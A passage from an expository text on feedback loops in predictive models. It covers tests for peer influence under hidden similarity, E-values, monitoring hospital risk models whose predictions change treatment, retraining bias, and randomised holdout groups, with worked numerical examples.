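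Another approach uses negative controls, which are variables that depend on the hidden trait but can't take part in the influence. For example, Joey's default this year can't have caused payments that Ian missed before they met, so an association between the two is a sign of hidden similarity. *Identification and Estimation of Causal Peer Effects Using Double Negative Controls* (2021) combines such an outcome with an exposure that can't affect the outcome of interest. Under further assumptions, the pair is enough to estimate the influence as well as detect the confounding.

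Shalizi and Thomas also suggested settling for bounds on the influence, an approach called partial identification. *Statistical Tests for Contagion in Observational Social Network Studies* (Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2012) gives lower bounds that hold whatever the hidden traits are. The method needs repeated observations of pairs of friends.

Suppose researchers observe many pairs of friends, Alice and Bob, at four times and record whether each does something (1) or not (0). If Alice has no influence, Bob's chance of switching depends only on his current state and his hidden traits. If that chance also stays constant over time, the sequences 0100 and 0010 are equally likely for him whatever Alice did, because both start at 0 and contain the same three transitions in a different order. So if Bob's sequence is 0010 more often than 0100 in pairs where Alice's was 0100, hidden traits alone can't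 explain the difference.

On 400,000 samples from Shalizi and Thomas's simulation without influence, two tests of this kind gave p-values of 0.54 and 0.25, so neither raised a false alarm. On their copying model, the p-value was about 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰. In data from the Framingham Heart Study, which followed people's health for decades, a test rejected, with 99% confidence, the hypothesis that hidden traits alone explained friends' weight changes. Even hidden traits and influence together could not explain the smoking data, and Ver Steeg and Galstyan suspect a common outside cause, such as new restrictions on smoking.

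The test assumes that the chances of switching stay constant, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rule out intrinsic drift. If a recession makes defaults more likely at the third observation, 0010 becomes more common than 0100 for everyone, and the test can raise an alarm even when there is no influence. The method therefore no longer needs to assume that hidden traits are absent, but it must assume that outside conditions stay the same.

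### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

When nobody can rule out a hidden cause, a sensitivity analysis shows how strong it would have to be to explain the result. Suppose that, among borrowers with the same recorded features, 12% default after a "high risk" prediction and 6% after a "low risk" one, a risk ratio of 2. The analysis would show how strong the effect of an unrecorded cause, such as insecure work, would have to be to account for all of that ratio.

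Let a be the factor by which insecure work multiplies the risk of default, and b the factor by which it is more common in the "high risk" group. Clark (2026), in *Sensitivity Bounds and Conservative Inference for Contagion under Latent Homophily*, uses an inequality by Ding and VanderWeele, which implies that such a cause can produce a risk ratio of at most

ab / (a + b − 1).

If a is 3, b must be at least 4 for this to reach 2. For example, suppose that borrowers with secure work default at a rate of 4% and those with insecure work at 12%. If everyone in the "high risk" group has insecure work, but only a quarter of the "low risk" group does, the two groups default at rates of 12% and 6%, even if the predictions have no effect. If insecure work only doubled the risk, no difference in how common it was in the two groups could fully explain this twofold gap in default rates.

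Setting a = b gives a single number, called the E-value. For an observed ratio R, it is

R + √(R(R − 1)),

or about 3.4 when R is 2. Sampling error calls for a second calculation. If the confidence interval for the ratio starts at 1.3, a hidden cause with a and b of about 1.9 is enough to bring that lower limit down to 1. *Prospective Associations Between Social Connectedness and Mental Health* reports both figures for its link between social connectedness and later depression: 2.08 for the estimate and 1.68 for the confidence limit.

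Whether 3.4 is large depends on the subject. *Anthropogenic landscapes and vector-borne disease dynamics*, a study of disease in Colombia, compares the hypothetical hidden cause with the strongest measured cause. If a previous default is the bank's strongest recorded predictor and only doubles the risk, a hidden cause that more than triples it seems unlikely. The analysis also requires similar borrowers to have received different predictions, so it can't make a comparison based on a deterministic model valid.

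Clark applies the inequality to influence between people with social ties. Hidden similarity can distort the figures both for people with affected contacts and for people without them, so he divides the observed ratio by two such factors. The combined factor is about 1.27 if every a and b is 1.5, and about 1.78 if every one is 2. An observed ratio of 1.5 between friends would therefore still indicate influence in the first case but not in the second.

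He applies this to the US bank rescue of 2008. The House of Representatives rejected the bill, then passed an amended version four days later, after 58 members had switched from no to yes. The evidence that members influenced each other's votes held up if hidden similarity was mild, but not if it was moderate or strong.

### Reporting a null result

A small test will usually find "no significant effect", so that result is not very informative by itself. A report is more useful if it gives the range of effects consistent with the data. Suppose a bank runs the coin-flip test on 3,840 borrowers per label, and 10.2% default after "high risk" and 10.0% after "low risk". The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.1 to 1.5 percentage points. If officers read only half of the labels, a "high risk" label that is read could still raise the default rate by up to about 3 points compared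 with a "low risk" one.

A result from records without randomisation also needs an allowance for hidden causes. If a and b could each be 2, the bounding factor is 1.33, so the true risk ratio could be as high as 1.33 when the observed ratio is 1. Because the checkerboard detector doesn't estimate an effect, its users should report which feedback strengths it would probably have detected and whether the stream might already have been saturated.

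The report should also name the people and channels the test covered. A test among current borrowers, for example, can't measure how many people the model discouraged from applying. The main entries for the bank might be these.

| Entry | What the bank reports |
|---|---|
| Effect excluded | An average increase of more than 1.5 points, or a decrease of more than 1.1, in defaults within a year |
| Channels covered | Anything a label prompted that changed the same borrower's repayments to this bank, including actions nobody recorded |
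| Channels outside the test | Discouraged applicants, defaults at other lenders, effects on neighbours, other companies' models, effects after the first year |
| Effects that may have cancelled out | Harm to some borrowers and equal benefit to others |

A larger sample would narrow the range in the first row but would not cover the channels outside the test. The bank would have to randomise by town to include neighbours, and it would need other lenders' records to include defaults elsewhere.

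## Monitoring a model whose predictions trigger action

A bank may not know whether its risk labels change what borrowers do, whereas a hospital that uses a model to decide who gets extra care wants the predictions to change what happens to patients. The hospital still has to check whether the model is accurate, but the extra care alters the outcomes it would check against.

In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) study this problem with a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions within 30 days of discharge. After seeing a patient's predicted risk, clinicians either schedule an appointment for five days after discharge or plan no follow-up. The model's positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of patients labelled high risk who are readmitted, and its negative predictive value (NPV) is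 the share labelled low risk who are not.

### Correct warnings that look false

Suppose the model labels 200 of 1,000 patients high risk and the other 800 low risk. Without follow-up, 50% of the high-risk patients and 10% of the low-risk patients would return. The PPV would then be 50% and the NPV 90%. Clinicians schedule follow-up for most high-risk patients and for some low-risk patients who look unwell. Follow-up prevents half of the returns that would otherwise occur.

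| Label and care | Patients | Would return without follow-up | Actually return |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, follow-up | 160 | 86 | 43 |
| High risk, no follow-up | 40 | 14 | 14 |
| Low risk, follow-up | 100 | 30 | 15 |
| Low risk, no follow-up | 700 | 50 | 50 |

Only 57 of the 200 high-risk patients return, so the measured PPV falls to 28.5%. Among low-risk patients, 65 of 800 return, and the NPV rises to 91.9%. The model is as good as before at predicting what would happen without follow-up, and 58 fewer patients return. A hospital that looked only at the PPV might withdraw the model, even though the PPV fell because follow-up prevented returns.

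Leaving out the patients who received follow-up does not solve the problem. Among the remaining patients, the PPV is 14/40 = 35% and the NPV is 650/700 = 92.9%. Clinicians chose the sicker patients for follow-up in both the predicted-positive and predicted-negative groups, so the patients without follow-up were healthier than average.

The higher NPV can also hide intrinsic drift. If low-risk patients become more likely to return for outside reasons, the model will get worse, but its measured NPV will move closer to the training figure, falling from 91.9% towards 90%.

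### Choosing what to monitor

Feng and colleagues define the quantity to monitor in terms of what would happen under each treatment. Let a be 1 for follow-up and 0 for none, and let Y(a) be 1 if the patient would return under treatment a. The model predicts a risk for each treatment, and ŷ(X, a) is the resulting label, 1 for high risk and 0 for low. The predictive values are then

Pr(Y(a) = v | ŷ(X, a) = v),

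with v = 1 for the PPV and v = 0 for the NPV. This covers every patient with the label, including those who received the other treatment. In the example, the PPV without follow-up is still 50%.

Feng and colleagues compare three criteria that a hospital could monitor:

1. The average PPV and NPV stay above fixed limits under both treatments. This is the easiest criterion to interpret, but it can miss a decline among older patients if predictions for younger patients improve.

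2. The PPV and NPV stay above their limits within each of several chosen subgroups. The hospital needs more data to set these limits, and it must allow for the extra false alarms that come from testing many groups.

3. The model is not overconfident for any type of patient. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, a predicted risk of 80% requires a true risk of at least 78%, and a predicted risk of 10% requires a true risk of at most 12%. An alarm may mean that the model has got worse, or that it was badly calibrated from the start.

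The third criterion covers errors in only one direction. If the model predicts a 70% risk and the true risk is 90%, the prediction is wrong but not overconfident, so it meets the criterion.

### Weighting patients by their chance of treatment

The hospital can estimate the PPV without follow-up by using inverse-propensity weighting, which corrects for how clinicians select patients. The propensity is a patient's chance of receiving a given treatment.

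Suppose 100 of the 200 high-risk patients are frail. Without follow-up, 80 of the frail patients and 20 of the others would return. Clinicians leave 10% of the frail patients and 30% of the others without follow-up. Of these 10 frail patients, 8 return, and of the 30 others, 6 do. Each frail patient in this group stands for 1/0.1 = 10 frail patients, and each of the others stands for 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The weighted number of returns is

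8/0.1 + 6/0.3 = 80 + 20 = 100,

which is 50% of the 200 high-risk patients, the correct PPV.

Every type of patient must have some chance of receiving each treatment, a condition called positivity. If clinicians scheduled follow-up for all frail patients, the hospital would have no data on how frail patients do without it. If frail patients had only a 1% chance of going without follow-up, a single one who did and then returned would count as 100 patients, half of the high-risk group. Feng and colleagues note that positivity is more likely to fail when the model is more accurate. Clinicians who trust a model may follow its advice almost every time, which leaves little data for checking it.

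The hospital can guarantee positivity by randomising follow-up. Unlike the coin-flip test, this does not change the predictions, and the hospital can give the treatment the model recommends a higher probability. Because the hospital sets the probabilities, it also knows the correct weights.

If clinicians decide freely whom to follow up, the hospital has to estimate the propensities in a preliminary study after deployment and watch for later changes in clinicians' habits. It must also assume that its records include every reason for follow-up that affects the risk of return. If clinicians favour patients who live alone, but the records don't show who does, the weights will be wrong.

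The test for overconfidence needs no weighting because it compares each patient's outcome with the prediction for the treatment that patient received. For the same reason, it has little power to detect errors in predictions for combinations of patient and treatment that rarely occur. The table shows what each procedure needs.

| Criterion | With randomised follow-up | When clinicians decide |
|---|---|---|
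| Average predictive values | Positivity | Positivity, a preliminary study, and records of all relevant reasons for treatment |
| Predictive values in subgroups | Positivity and a limit for each subgroup | The same as for average values, plus a limit for each subgroup |
| No overconfidence | A choice of subgroups and tolerance | The same choice, and records of all relevant reasons for treatment |

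Comparing weighted and unweighted figures also helps explain drift. If the unweighted PPV falls to 28.5% while the weighted one stays at 50%, follow-up accounts for the fall. If the weighted PPV falls too, something other than follow-up has changed the risk. The difference between the two figures does not measure the model's effect, because it includes the effect of follow-up that clinicians would have scheduled without the model.

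### Control charts and repeated tests

A hospital wants to find out about a faulty model quickly, while new patients keep arriving. A control chart plots a running statistic and raises an alarm when it crosses a limit. Feng and colleagues use versions of the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. For a PPV that should be at least c, and without weighting, the statistic after t high-risk patients is

C(t) = max over τ of Σ (c − Yᵢ), summed from patient τ to patient t,

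where Yᵢ is 1 if patient i returns. With c = 0.5, each patient who stays out of hospital adds 0.5 and each one who returns subtracts 0.5. The maximum is there because nobody knows when a change began, so the chart tries every possible starting point.

If the PPV drops from 50% to 40%, the sum grows by 0.1 per patient on average, reaching 10 after 100 patients and 40 after 400. Its standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of patients, from about 5 after 100 to 10 after 400, so a lasting decline eventually becomes distinguishable from chance. But the sum of the unweighted outcomes from the example also grows, by 0.215 per high-risk patient, so a chart that uses them would raise an alarm about a model that still predicts correctly.

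Repeated checks need their own error control. If a hospital runs an ordinary 5% test on each month's new patients, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, even if the model never gets worse. A control chart can limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period.

In their simulations, Feng and colleagues set this chance at 10% over 4,000 patients. They checked the data in 80 batches of 50, so spreading the 10% evenly allows about 0.125% per check. To set the limit for each check, they simulated many series of outcomes in which the true risks differed from the predictions by as much as the third criterion allows, and chose the limit that only the permitted share of these series would cross.

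### Six procedures in simulation

Feng and colleagues tested each criterion with both sources of data. They trained a model on 5,000 simulated patients, kept it fixed, and changed the true risks after 500 patients had passed through the monitor. The twelve settings differed in whether the change affected outcomes with or without follow-up, whether it covered all patients or one of two subgroups, and whether it moved risks by 10 or 20 percentage points. The monitors had the correct definition of only one of the subgroups.

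The simulated clinicians followed the model closely. When the model predicted that follow-up would cut a patient's risk by 50 percentage points, they scheduled follow-up 95% of the time, compared with 73% under the randomised scheme.

A seventh chart made no correction for treatment. It raised an alarm fastest when risks changed for all patients, partly because deployment had already lowered the PPV it tracked, but it was among the slowest in other settings.

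Of the six corrected procedures, the two that tested for overconfidence were consistently the most powerful. Their advantage tended to be larger when the change was small or affected fewer patients. Monitoring subgroups did better or worse than monitoring the average, depending on how many patients the change affected and whether they belonged to a known subgroup.

Randomised data sped up detection when the change affected outcomes for patients with follow-up, but slowed it when the change affected outcomes for patients without follow-up. The simulated clinicians left more patients without follow-up than the random scheme did, so they produced more data on that group. The source of the data made little difference to the overconfidence test. Feng and colleagues therefore think that running this test on ordinary clinical data is a reasonable choice for the readmission model.

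However, the simulated changes suited this test because they moved true risks towards 50%, which makes predictions overconfident. The test could miss a change in the opposite direction. The researchers also assumed that they knew the clinicians' propensities almost exactly and that the clinicians had no unrecorded reasons for their decisions. The results therefore don't show how well the procedures work on ordinary clinical data when these assumptions fail.

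### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Follow-up care can make a useful model look inaccurate. Treatment decisions can also hide the harm a model does by making its predictions look accurate. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a medical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the centre trains a model to predict six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. It then treats only patients with good predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who would have benefited.

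Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing ones.

| Tumour | Survive when the centre treats everyone | Survive when the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing | 40 | 20 |

The AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of accuracy. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counted as half. After deployment the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, although 20 more patients die. The two groups now differ more in survival, so the model better separates survivors from patients who died.

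Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a simple setting in which the feature has two values and the mix of patients stays the same. Before deployment, the hospital treated everyone or no one. Afterward, it treats only the group with the higher predicted chance of the outcome. If treatment does not lower the chance of the outcome in either group, the AUC cannot fall after deployment. Deployment harms patients if it withdraws a treatment that helped them or starts one that makes them worse. Neither result depends on how accurate the model was at the start.

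A falling AUC can likewise be a good sign. Suppose a hospital used to give no patients a certain heart drug, and now gives it to those a model predicts are at high risk of a heart attack. If the drug works, their risk moves closer to that of other patients, and the model separates the two groups less well. In this setting, the old treatment policy and whether AUC rose or fell together show whether deployment did harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend this check only for models that hospitals have already deployed without proper evaluation. The check also requires that nothing else changed the outcomes.

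The researchers simulated a range of treatment effects to see whether harmful cases occurred only under extreme conditions. Some occurred with ordinary effect sizes, and in some of these the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

Calibration is more informative in the radiotherapy example. A model is calibrated if its predictions match observed rates, so that 40% of patients with a predicted survival of 40% survive. The original model predicted 40% for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survived after deployment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model in their setting is calibrated both before and after deployment, deploying it did not change any group's outcomes. Either treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients whose outcomes did not depend on it. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

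Intrinsic drift can invalidate this conclusion. Suppose a new drug raises survival among patients with fast-growing tumours by 20 percentage points just as the centre deploys its model. Without radiotherapy, 40% of these patients survive, as the model predicted, although 60% might have survived with both treatments. The AUC and calibration match their old values, so neither reveals the harm.

### Retraining on changed outcomes

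Retraining can also restore calibration. In the original radiotherapy example, a new model would predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours, and the centre's treatment policy would keep that prediction true. The new model would be performatively stable and would no longer show the calibration error that could have revealed the harm.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar hypothetical case involving ECMO, which uses a machine to add oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts 9% survival for a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure, and the hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose predicted survival is at least 10%. After such patients die without ECMO, the retrained model predicts 0%. Even if better machines could now save some such patients, the hospital's data would not show it.

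*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated this process using records of 31,269 intensive-care stays from a Boston hospital. About 10% of the patients died. The researchers assumed that when a model wrongly predicts death, doctors may switch the patient to palliative care, and the patient then dies. They therefore changed the recorded outcome from survival to death for some or all of these false positives, retrained the model on the altered records, and repeated these steps.

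A wrong prediction of survival is assumed to change nothing, because the patient would die even with treatment. A correct prediction of death doesn't change the outcome either, though it may change how the patient dies. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls such a prediction "operative" and one that changes the outcome "transformative". The two look the same in a hospital's records, because both appear as a prediction of death followed by a death.

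In one experiment, a logistic regression model began with a false positive rate of 20%, so it predicted death for 20% of patients who would survive. This rate kept rising with repeated updates, but the AUC stayed stable. The model still ranked patients in roughly the same order while predicting death for more of them. The researchers reset the cutoff after every update to keep the rate at 20%, but this step also went wrong because it relied on the altered records.

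Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 would die anyway, a false positive rate of 20% means 180 wrong predictions of death. If doctors act on all of these predictions and the patients die as a result, the records will show 280 deaths. Every patient the model predicted would die has died, so the measured false positive rate is zero. Adam and colleagues could measure the rise in the true rate only because they tested on outcomes that the model had not altered.

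Models that learned from all past data, including the original training set, got worse more slowly than models that learned only from recent data. Refitting on the past year alone was among the worst methods, although earlier research had recommended it for adapting to a new records system. In a test that followed the years in order, a model trained on data from 1996 and 1997 and never updated did better than one updated on outcomes altered by feedback, but worse than one updated on unaltered outcomes.

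In a follow-up study, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), Adam, Chang and colleagues looked for choices that slow the decline. Developers often set the cutoff to maximise the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found. On the intensive-care data, this gave a false positive rate of 19%. A cutoff with a slightly lower F1 score and a false positive rate of 9% led to better average performance after 2002.

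Human corrections helped more than their number would suggest. When people corrected a random half of the errors from a model with a 20% false positive rate, it degraded less over time than a model with a 10% rate and no corrections. About the same number of errors entered the data in both cases at the first update, but random corrections removed errors of every kind, while a stricter cutoff removed only those near the cutoff.

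Hospitals often run a silent trial before deployment, recording a model's predictions without showing them to clinicians. Adam and colleagues point out that such a trial cannot reveal this problem because hidden predictions don't affect anyone's care. Their results came from historical records they had altered, and in the worst case every error changed an outcome, so the results don't show how fast deployed models decline.

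Successful prevention causes the opposite error. *Model Updating After Interventions Paradoxically Introduces Bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) shows that a new risk score can be miscalibrated if the score it replaces was already prompting interventions. In the readmission example, a new model trained on production data would predict a risk of 28.5% for the high-risk group. If clinicians schedule follow-up only above 40%, these patients would no longer get it, and 100 of them would return instead of 57. A third model trained on those outcomes would predict 50%, and follow-up would resume. Retraining could then alternate between the two predictions indefinitely.

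### Hospital practice and regulators' guidance

Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, suggests that removing potentially confounded outcomes from the retraining data may reduce the bias. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving outcomes influenced by earlier decisions less statistical weight. Either approach can introduce a selection error. If the readmission hospital removes everyone who received follow-up, the remaining high-risk patients have a return rate of 35%, so a new model would still underestimate the 50% risk. The hospital would also have to weight the remaining patients by their propensities.

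To do any of this, a hospital needs to know whose care the predictions changed. University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* draws this conclusion from a simulation study by researchers at the university and the Icahn School of Medicine. The study examined how using one model affects its own later performance and that of other models. For example, using one model to prevent kidney failure could change the death rates from which another model learns. A hospital that kept a separate log for each model would miss this effect.

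Regulators have paid little attention to these effects in their guidance. Van Amsterdam and colleagues reviewed the US Food and Drug Administration's principles on good machine learning practice (2021) and on planned model changes (2023), along with a paper from the European Medicines Agency. They found that the monitoring in these documents centres on predictive performance. In the radiotherapy example, a centre that monitored this way could report an improved AUC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

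Balcarcel and colleagues add that TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for reporting studies of prediction models, does not require researchers to report how predictions and the resulting treatment might affect later performance. They also suggest recording how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If clinicians usually follow them and accuracy falls, the treatment may be working or the model may have become worse, so the hospital would still need to estimate what would have happened without the treatment.

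## Validation data the model has not touched

The most direct way to learn what data would look like without a model is to keep the model from affecting some people and compare their data with everyone else's. Neither a fresh sample of production data nor an old dataset can replace this group.

A fresh random sample of production data includes whatever effects the model has had on it. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk of illness is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. Doctors treat patients more intensively when the predicted risk is higher, so a score of 30% might prompt a mild treatment that leaves the true risk at 30%. The outcomes of such patients will confirm the score, however many the hospital samples. The hospital can discover the 50% untreated risk only if some patients go without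 the score.

A dataset collected before deployment is free of the model's influence, but any difference between it and today's data also reflects everything else that has changed since.

### Separating influence from change in the world

Suppose customers spent 10 euros a week before a retailer deployed its model. As in the earlier example, a prediction of p adds 0.5p to what they spend. The economy has since improved, so customers the model does not affect now spend 12 euros. Repeated retraining has brought the prediction to 24, and customers it does affect spend 12 + 0.5 × 24 = 24. The latest training data and the production data both average 24, so the gap between them is zero.

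If the retailer has kept a random group of customers unexposed, it can split the change since deployment:

total change = (unexposed now − before deployment) + (exposed now − unexposed now)

24 − 10 = (12 − 10) + (24 − 12)

14 = 2 + 12.

Changes unrelated to the model account for 2 euros of the increase, and the model accounts for 12. With only the old dataset, the retailer would know that spending had risen by 14 euros but not how much of the rise was due to the model. The total increase can also be smaller than the model's effect. If a recession had lowered unexposed spending to 7 euros, retraining would have settled at 14 euros. Spending would then have risen by only 4 euros since deployment, although the model was adding 7.

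The equation always holds, because the unexposed average cancels out. It works for any average, including the share of customers in each spending band, so the retailer can apply it band by band to the whole distribution. Distances such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic don't add up like this, but the retailer can compute each group's distance from the training data separately. Here the exposed average equals the training average of 24 euros, and the unexposed average differs from it by 12 euros. If the groups are comparable, the model has produced the agreement between training and production data.

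An error in the unexposed average moves part of the change from one term to the other. If the unexposed group happens to average 13 euros instead of 12, the retailer will attribute 3 euros to the world and 11 to the model. The total is still 14, so it gives no warning. For individual spending with standard deviation s, and with n₀ unexposed and n₁ exposed customers, the standard error of the estimated influence is

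s√(1/n₀ + 1/n₁).

When s is 5 euros and nearly all customers are exposed, a holdout of about 196 customers gives 80% power to detect an influence of 1 euro.

The 12 euros are the model's effect under current conditions. In the old economy, the same system would have settled at 20 euros and added 10.

### What makes the comparison fair

The two groups must be comparable, meaning that they would have had the same average if the model had affected neither. Random assignment makes them comparable at the start, apart from chance differences, but they may not stay that way. Feng and colleagues point out that a hospital's use of an algorithm can lead patients to join or leave. If the retailer's biggest spenders leave when they get no offers, average spending among the customers who remain in the holdout will be lower than it would have been for the whole group. The retailer should try to follow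 everyone it assigned, including those who left.

Past exposure causes a similar problem. A customer who joins the holdout after years of targeted advertising may keep some of the habits the advertising created. If such customers spend 15 euros instead of 12, the estimated influence will be 9 euros instead of 12. Starting the holdout at launch avoids this.

The comparison also assumes no spillover. If exposed customers pass offers on to unexposed friends, the retailer will count some of the model's influence as change in the world.

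The organisation must also measure outcomes the same way in both groups as it did before deployment. Feng and colleagues note that doctors may be more likely to readmit emergency patients whom a model has labelled high risk. A model can also affect testing. Suppose 10% of patients in each group have a disease. High scores prompt extra tests, so doctors find 90% of cases among exposed patients but only 60% among the others. The records will show rates of 9% and 6%, even though the disease is equally common in both groups.

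### Other sources of unexposed data

An organisation without a random holdout may have to use data that lie outside the model's influence in only some respects.

| Source | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random holdout since launch | Both change in the world and influence | People in it go without the model, and its data can leak into training |
| Items a recommender shows at random | What today's users choose when the model does not select the items | Earlier recommendations may have shaped the users' tastes |
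| Sites without the model | Current conditions where nobody uses it | Sites may differ or follow different trends |
| Outside surveys | People and events missing from the organisation's records | Surveys measure things differently |
| Text from before language models | Conditions before deployment | It does not show how people would write now |

A video platform might fill one slot in a hundred with a random video. The model doesn't choose what appears in that slot, which removes one of the ways it changes its data. But a user who came to like cooking videos through recommendations will also click on a random cooking video. To measure such changes in taste, the platform has to hold out users as well as items.

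Comparing sites that use the model with sites that don't requires a correction for differences that existed before the model was introduced. Suppose shops that adopted the model went from an average of 10 euros per customer to 24, while shops that did not adopt it went from 8 to 10. The current difference is 14 euros, but the shops already differed by 2, so the model's estimated effect is 12 euros. This assumes that, without the model, spending would have changed by the same amount at both kinds of shop. The assumption is easier to defend if a company introduces its model gradually and chooses at random which shops get it first.

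Outside surveys can help when the model determines what enters the records. Police records contain only the crimes that police learn about, so software that sends officers to a neighbourhood can increase the number of crimes recorded there. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac used a national survey and demographic data to estimate how many drug users lived in each area of Oakland, California. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but police had recorded drug crimes mostly in a few neighbourhoods. When Lum and Isaac ran a published predictive-policing algorithm on the police records, it would have sent officers mainly to those same neighbourhoods.

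This comparison shows that the records were a poor guide to where people used drugs. It does not measure the influence of software, because the officers had not been following the algorithm when they made the records. A city that uses such software could compare how surveys and records have changed since deployment, but it would have to assume that people's willingness to admit drug use had stayed the same.

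Text from before November 2022 contains no ChatGPT output, though it may contain machine translations. It supplies the "before deployment" figure in the equation but not the "unexposed now" figure. A developer could get the second figure by paying people to write new text without a model's help. Those people could still use words they had picked up from models, and the developer would count that influence as change in the world.

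### How many patients to hold out

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose using holdouts to train the next version of a medical risk score. Shortly before each update, the hospital selects patients at random and gives their clinicians no score. It then trains the new model on these patients' outcomes. As in the readmission example, untreated patients who received a score are not a substitute, because clinicians chose which patients to leave untreated.

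Each patient in the holdout goes without the score but makes the next version more accurate for everyone else. Let N be the total number of patients and n the number in the holdout. Let k₁ be the average cost per patient without a score, and k₂(n) the average cost with a score trained on n patients. The total cost is

ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

If more training data always help, but by less and less, this cost has a single minimum. Suppose, for example, that k₂(n) = c + a/n, where c is the cost with a perfectly trained score. Setting the derivative of ℓ to zero gives

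n = √(aN / (k₁ − c)).

For example, a hospital with 100,000 patients might want to minimize readmissions. If 5 more patients in every 100 are readmitted without a score than with a perfectly trained one, k₁ − c = 0.05. With a = 5, the best holdout has about 3,160 patients. About 158 extra readmissions occur among them because they go without the score, and about as many occur among everyone else because the new score is imperfectly trained. If the hospital had four times as many patients, the best holdout would be only twice as large, or 1.6% of patients instead of 3.2%.

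Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied their method to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors use a risk score to help decide which women should take aspirin to prevent it. The researchers assumed 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update every five years, so N was 400,000. The best holdout had 10,271 women, or 2.6%, with a 90% confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438. A method that assumes less about how accuracy improves with more data gave 13,313. The two sizes gave almost the same expected number of cases, 8,172 and 8,164. The researchers advise choosing a slightly larger holdout when in doubt, because the expected number of cases can rise faster when the holdout is too small than when it is too large.

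These figures illustrate the method more than they establish the right size for this score. The researchers had no access to the original patient data, so they estimated the learning curve from synthetic data. They also state that 63% of the risk remains after aspirin treatment, but their formula uses 37%.

A holdout that is large enough for training may be too small for measuring influence. The researchers give two values for the rate of pre-eclampsia without the score, 2.2% and 2.35%. Their expected total implies a rate of about 2.04% with the score. A holdout of 10,271 women would have about 20% power to detect a drop from 2.2% and about 55% power to detect a drop from 2.35%. For 80% power, the holdout would need roughly 80,000 women in the first case and 19,000 in the second.

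Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also compared holdouts with never updating the score and with retraining it on patients whose care it has influenced. With either alternative, the score's error does not disappear as the number of patients, N, grows, so the total excess cost grows at least in proportion to N. With a holdout and increasingly frequent updates, the total can grow in proportion to N^(2/3), so eight times as many patients lead to four times the excess cost instead of at least eight. The proof assumes that risks drift gradually and that a score loses value in proportion to its squared error. A sudden change, such as an epidemic, would break the first assumption, although a new holdout would help the hospital recover afterwards.

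### Ethical objections to holdouts

Patients in the holdout go without a tool that could help them. In the pre-eclampsia example, the researchers' figures imply about 17 extra cases among the held-out women, or 32 with the higher rate. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that without a holdout, the score becomes inaccurate for everyone, whereas a holdout limits the harm to a small group. They accept that this argument fails where it is unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score. They find holdouts easier to justify for tooth decay or minor sexually transmitted infections, where ordinary care is often good enough and a missed case does less harm.

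In reply, they compare total harm, which does not settle whether a hospital may impose a loss on particular patients without asking them. The objection is weaker when nobody yet knows whether the model helps. In the earlier radiotherapy example, an accurate model led doctors to withdraw a treatment that worked, so patients in a holdout would have been better off.

Clinicians can also contaminate a holdout. A doctor who has seen many scores may learn which patients usually get high ones and treat held-out patients accordingly. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning some clinicians only to held-out patients and the rest only to patients with scores. Randomising clinicians reduces statistical power, just as randomising towns does. If doctors permanently adopt what they have learned, the researchers regard the change as part of ordinary drift. This is reasonable for training a score to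 suit current practice, but in a measurement of influence it would hide an effect the model had on doctors.

### Holdouts that share training data

A holdout can change the deployed model if its data enter the training set. Suppose the retailer holds out half of its customers and retrains on everyone. The prediction then settles at 16 euros, exposed customers spend 20, and held-out customers spend 12. The measured influence of 8 euros is correct for the current arrangement, but it understates the 12 euros that the model would add if it reached everyone. With a tenth of customers held out, the measured influence is 10.9 euros. To measure the effect of full deployment, the retailer should train its model only on exposed customers.

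Influence can also reach a comparison group served by a different algorithm if that algorithm is trained on exposed users' data. This is the symbiosis bias described earlier. Brennan looked for it in a large test that boosted recently published content in some countries. Among the other countries, engagement with new content was higher where users watched more of the same content as users in the boosted countries. The boosted countries showed almost no such pattern.

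A likely explanation is that the shared system learned from users in boosted countries which new content to recommend. But countries with similar tastes may also have followed the same trends, and the study does not present this evidence as fully rigorous. In the same study's simulations, with 100 users and 1,000 items, the bias made users appear to accept an algorithm's recommendations up to nearly ten times as often as they really did.

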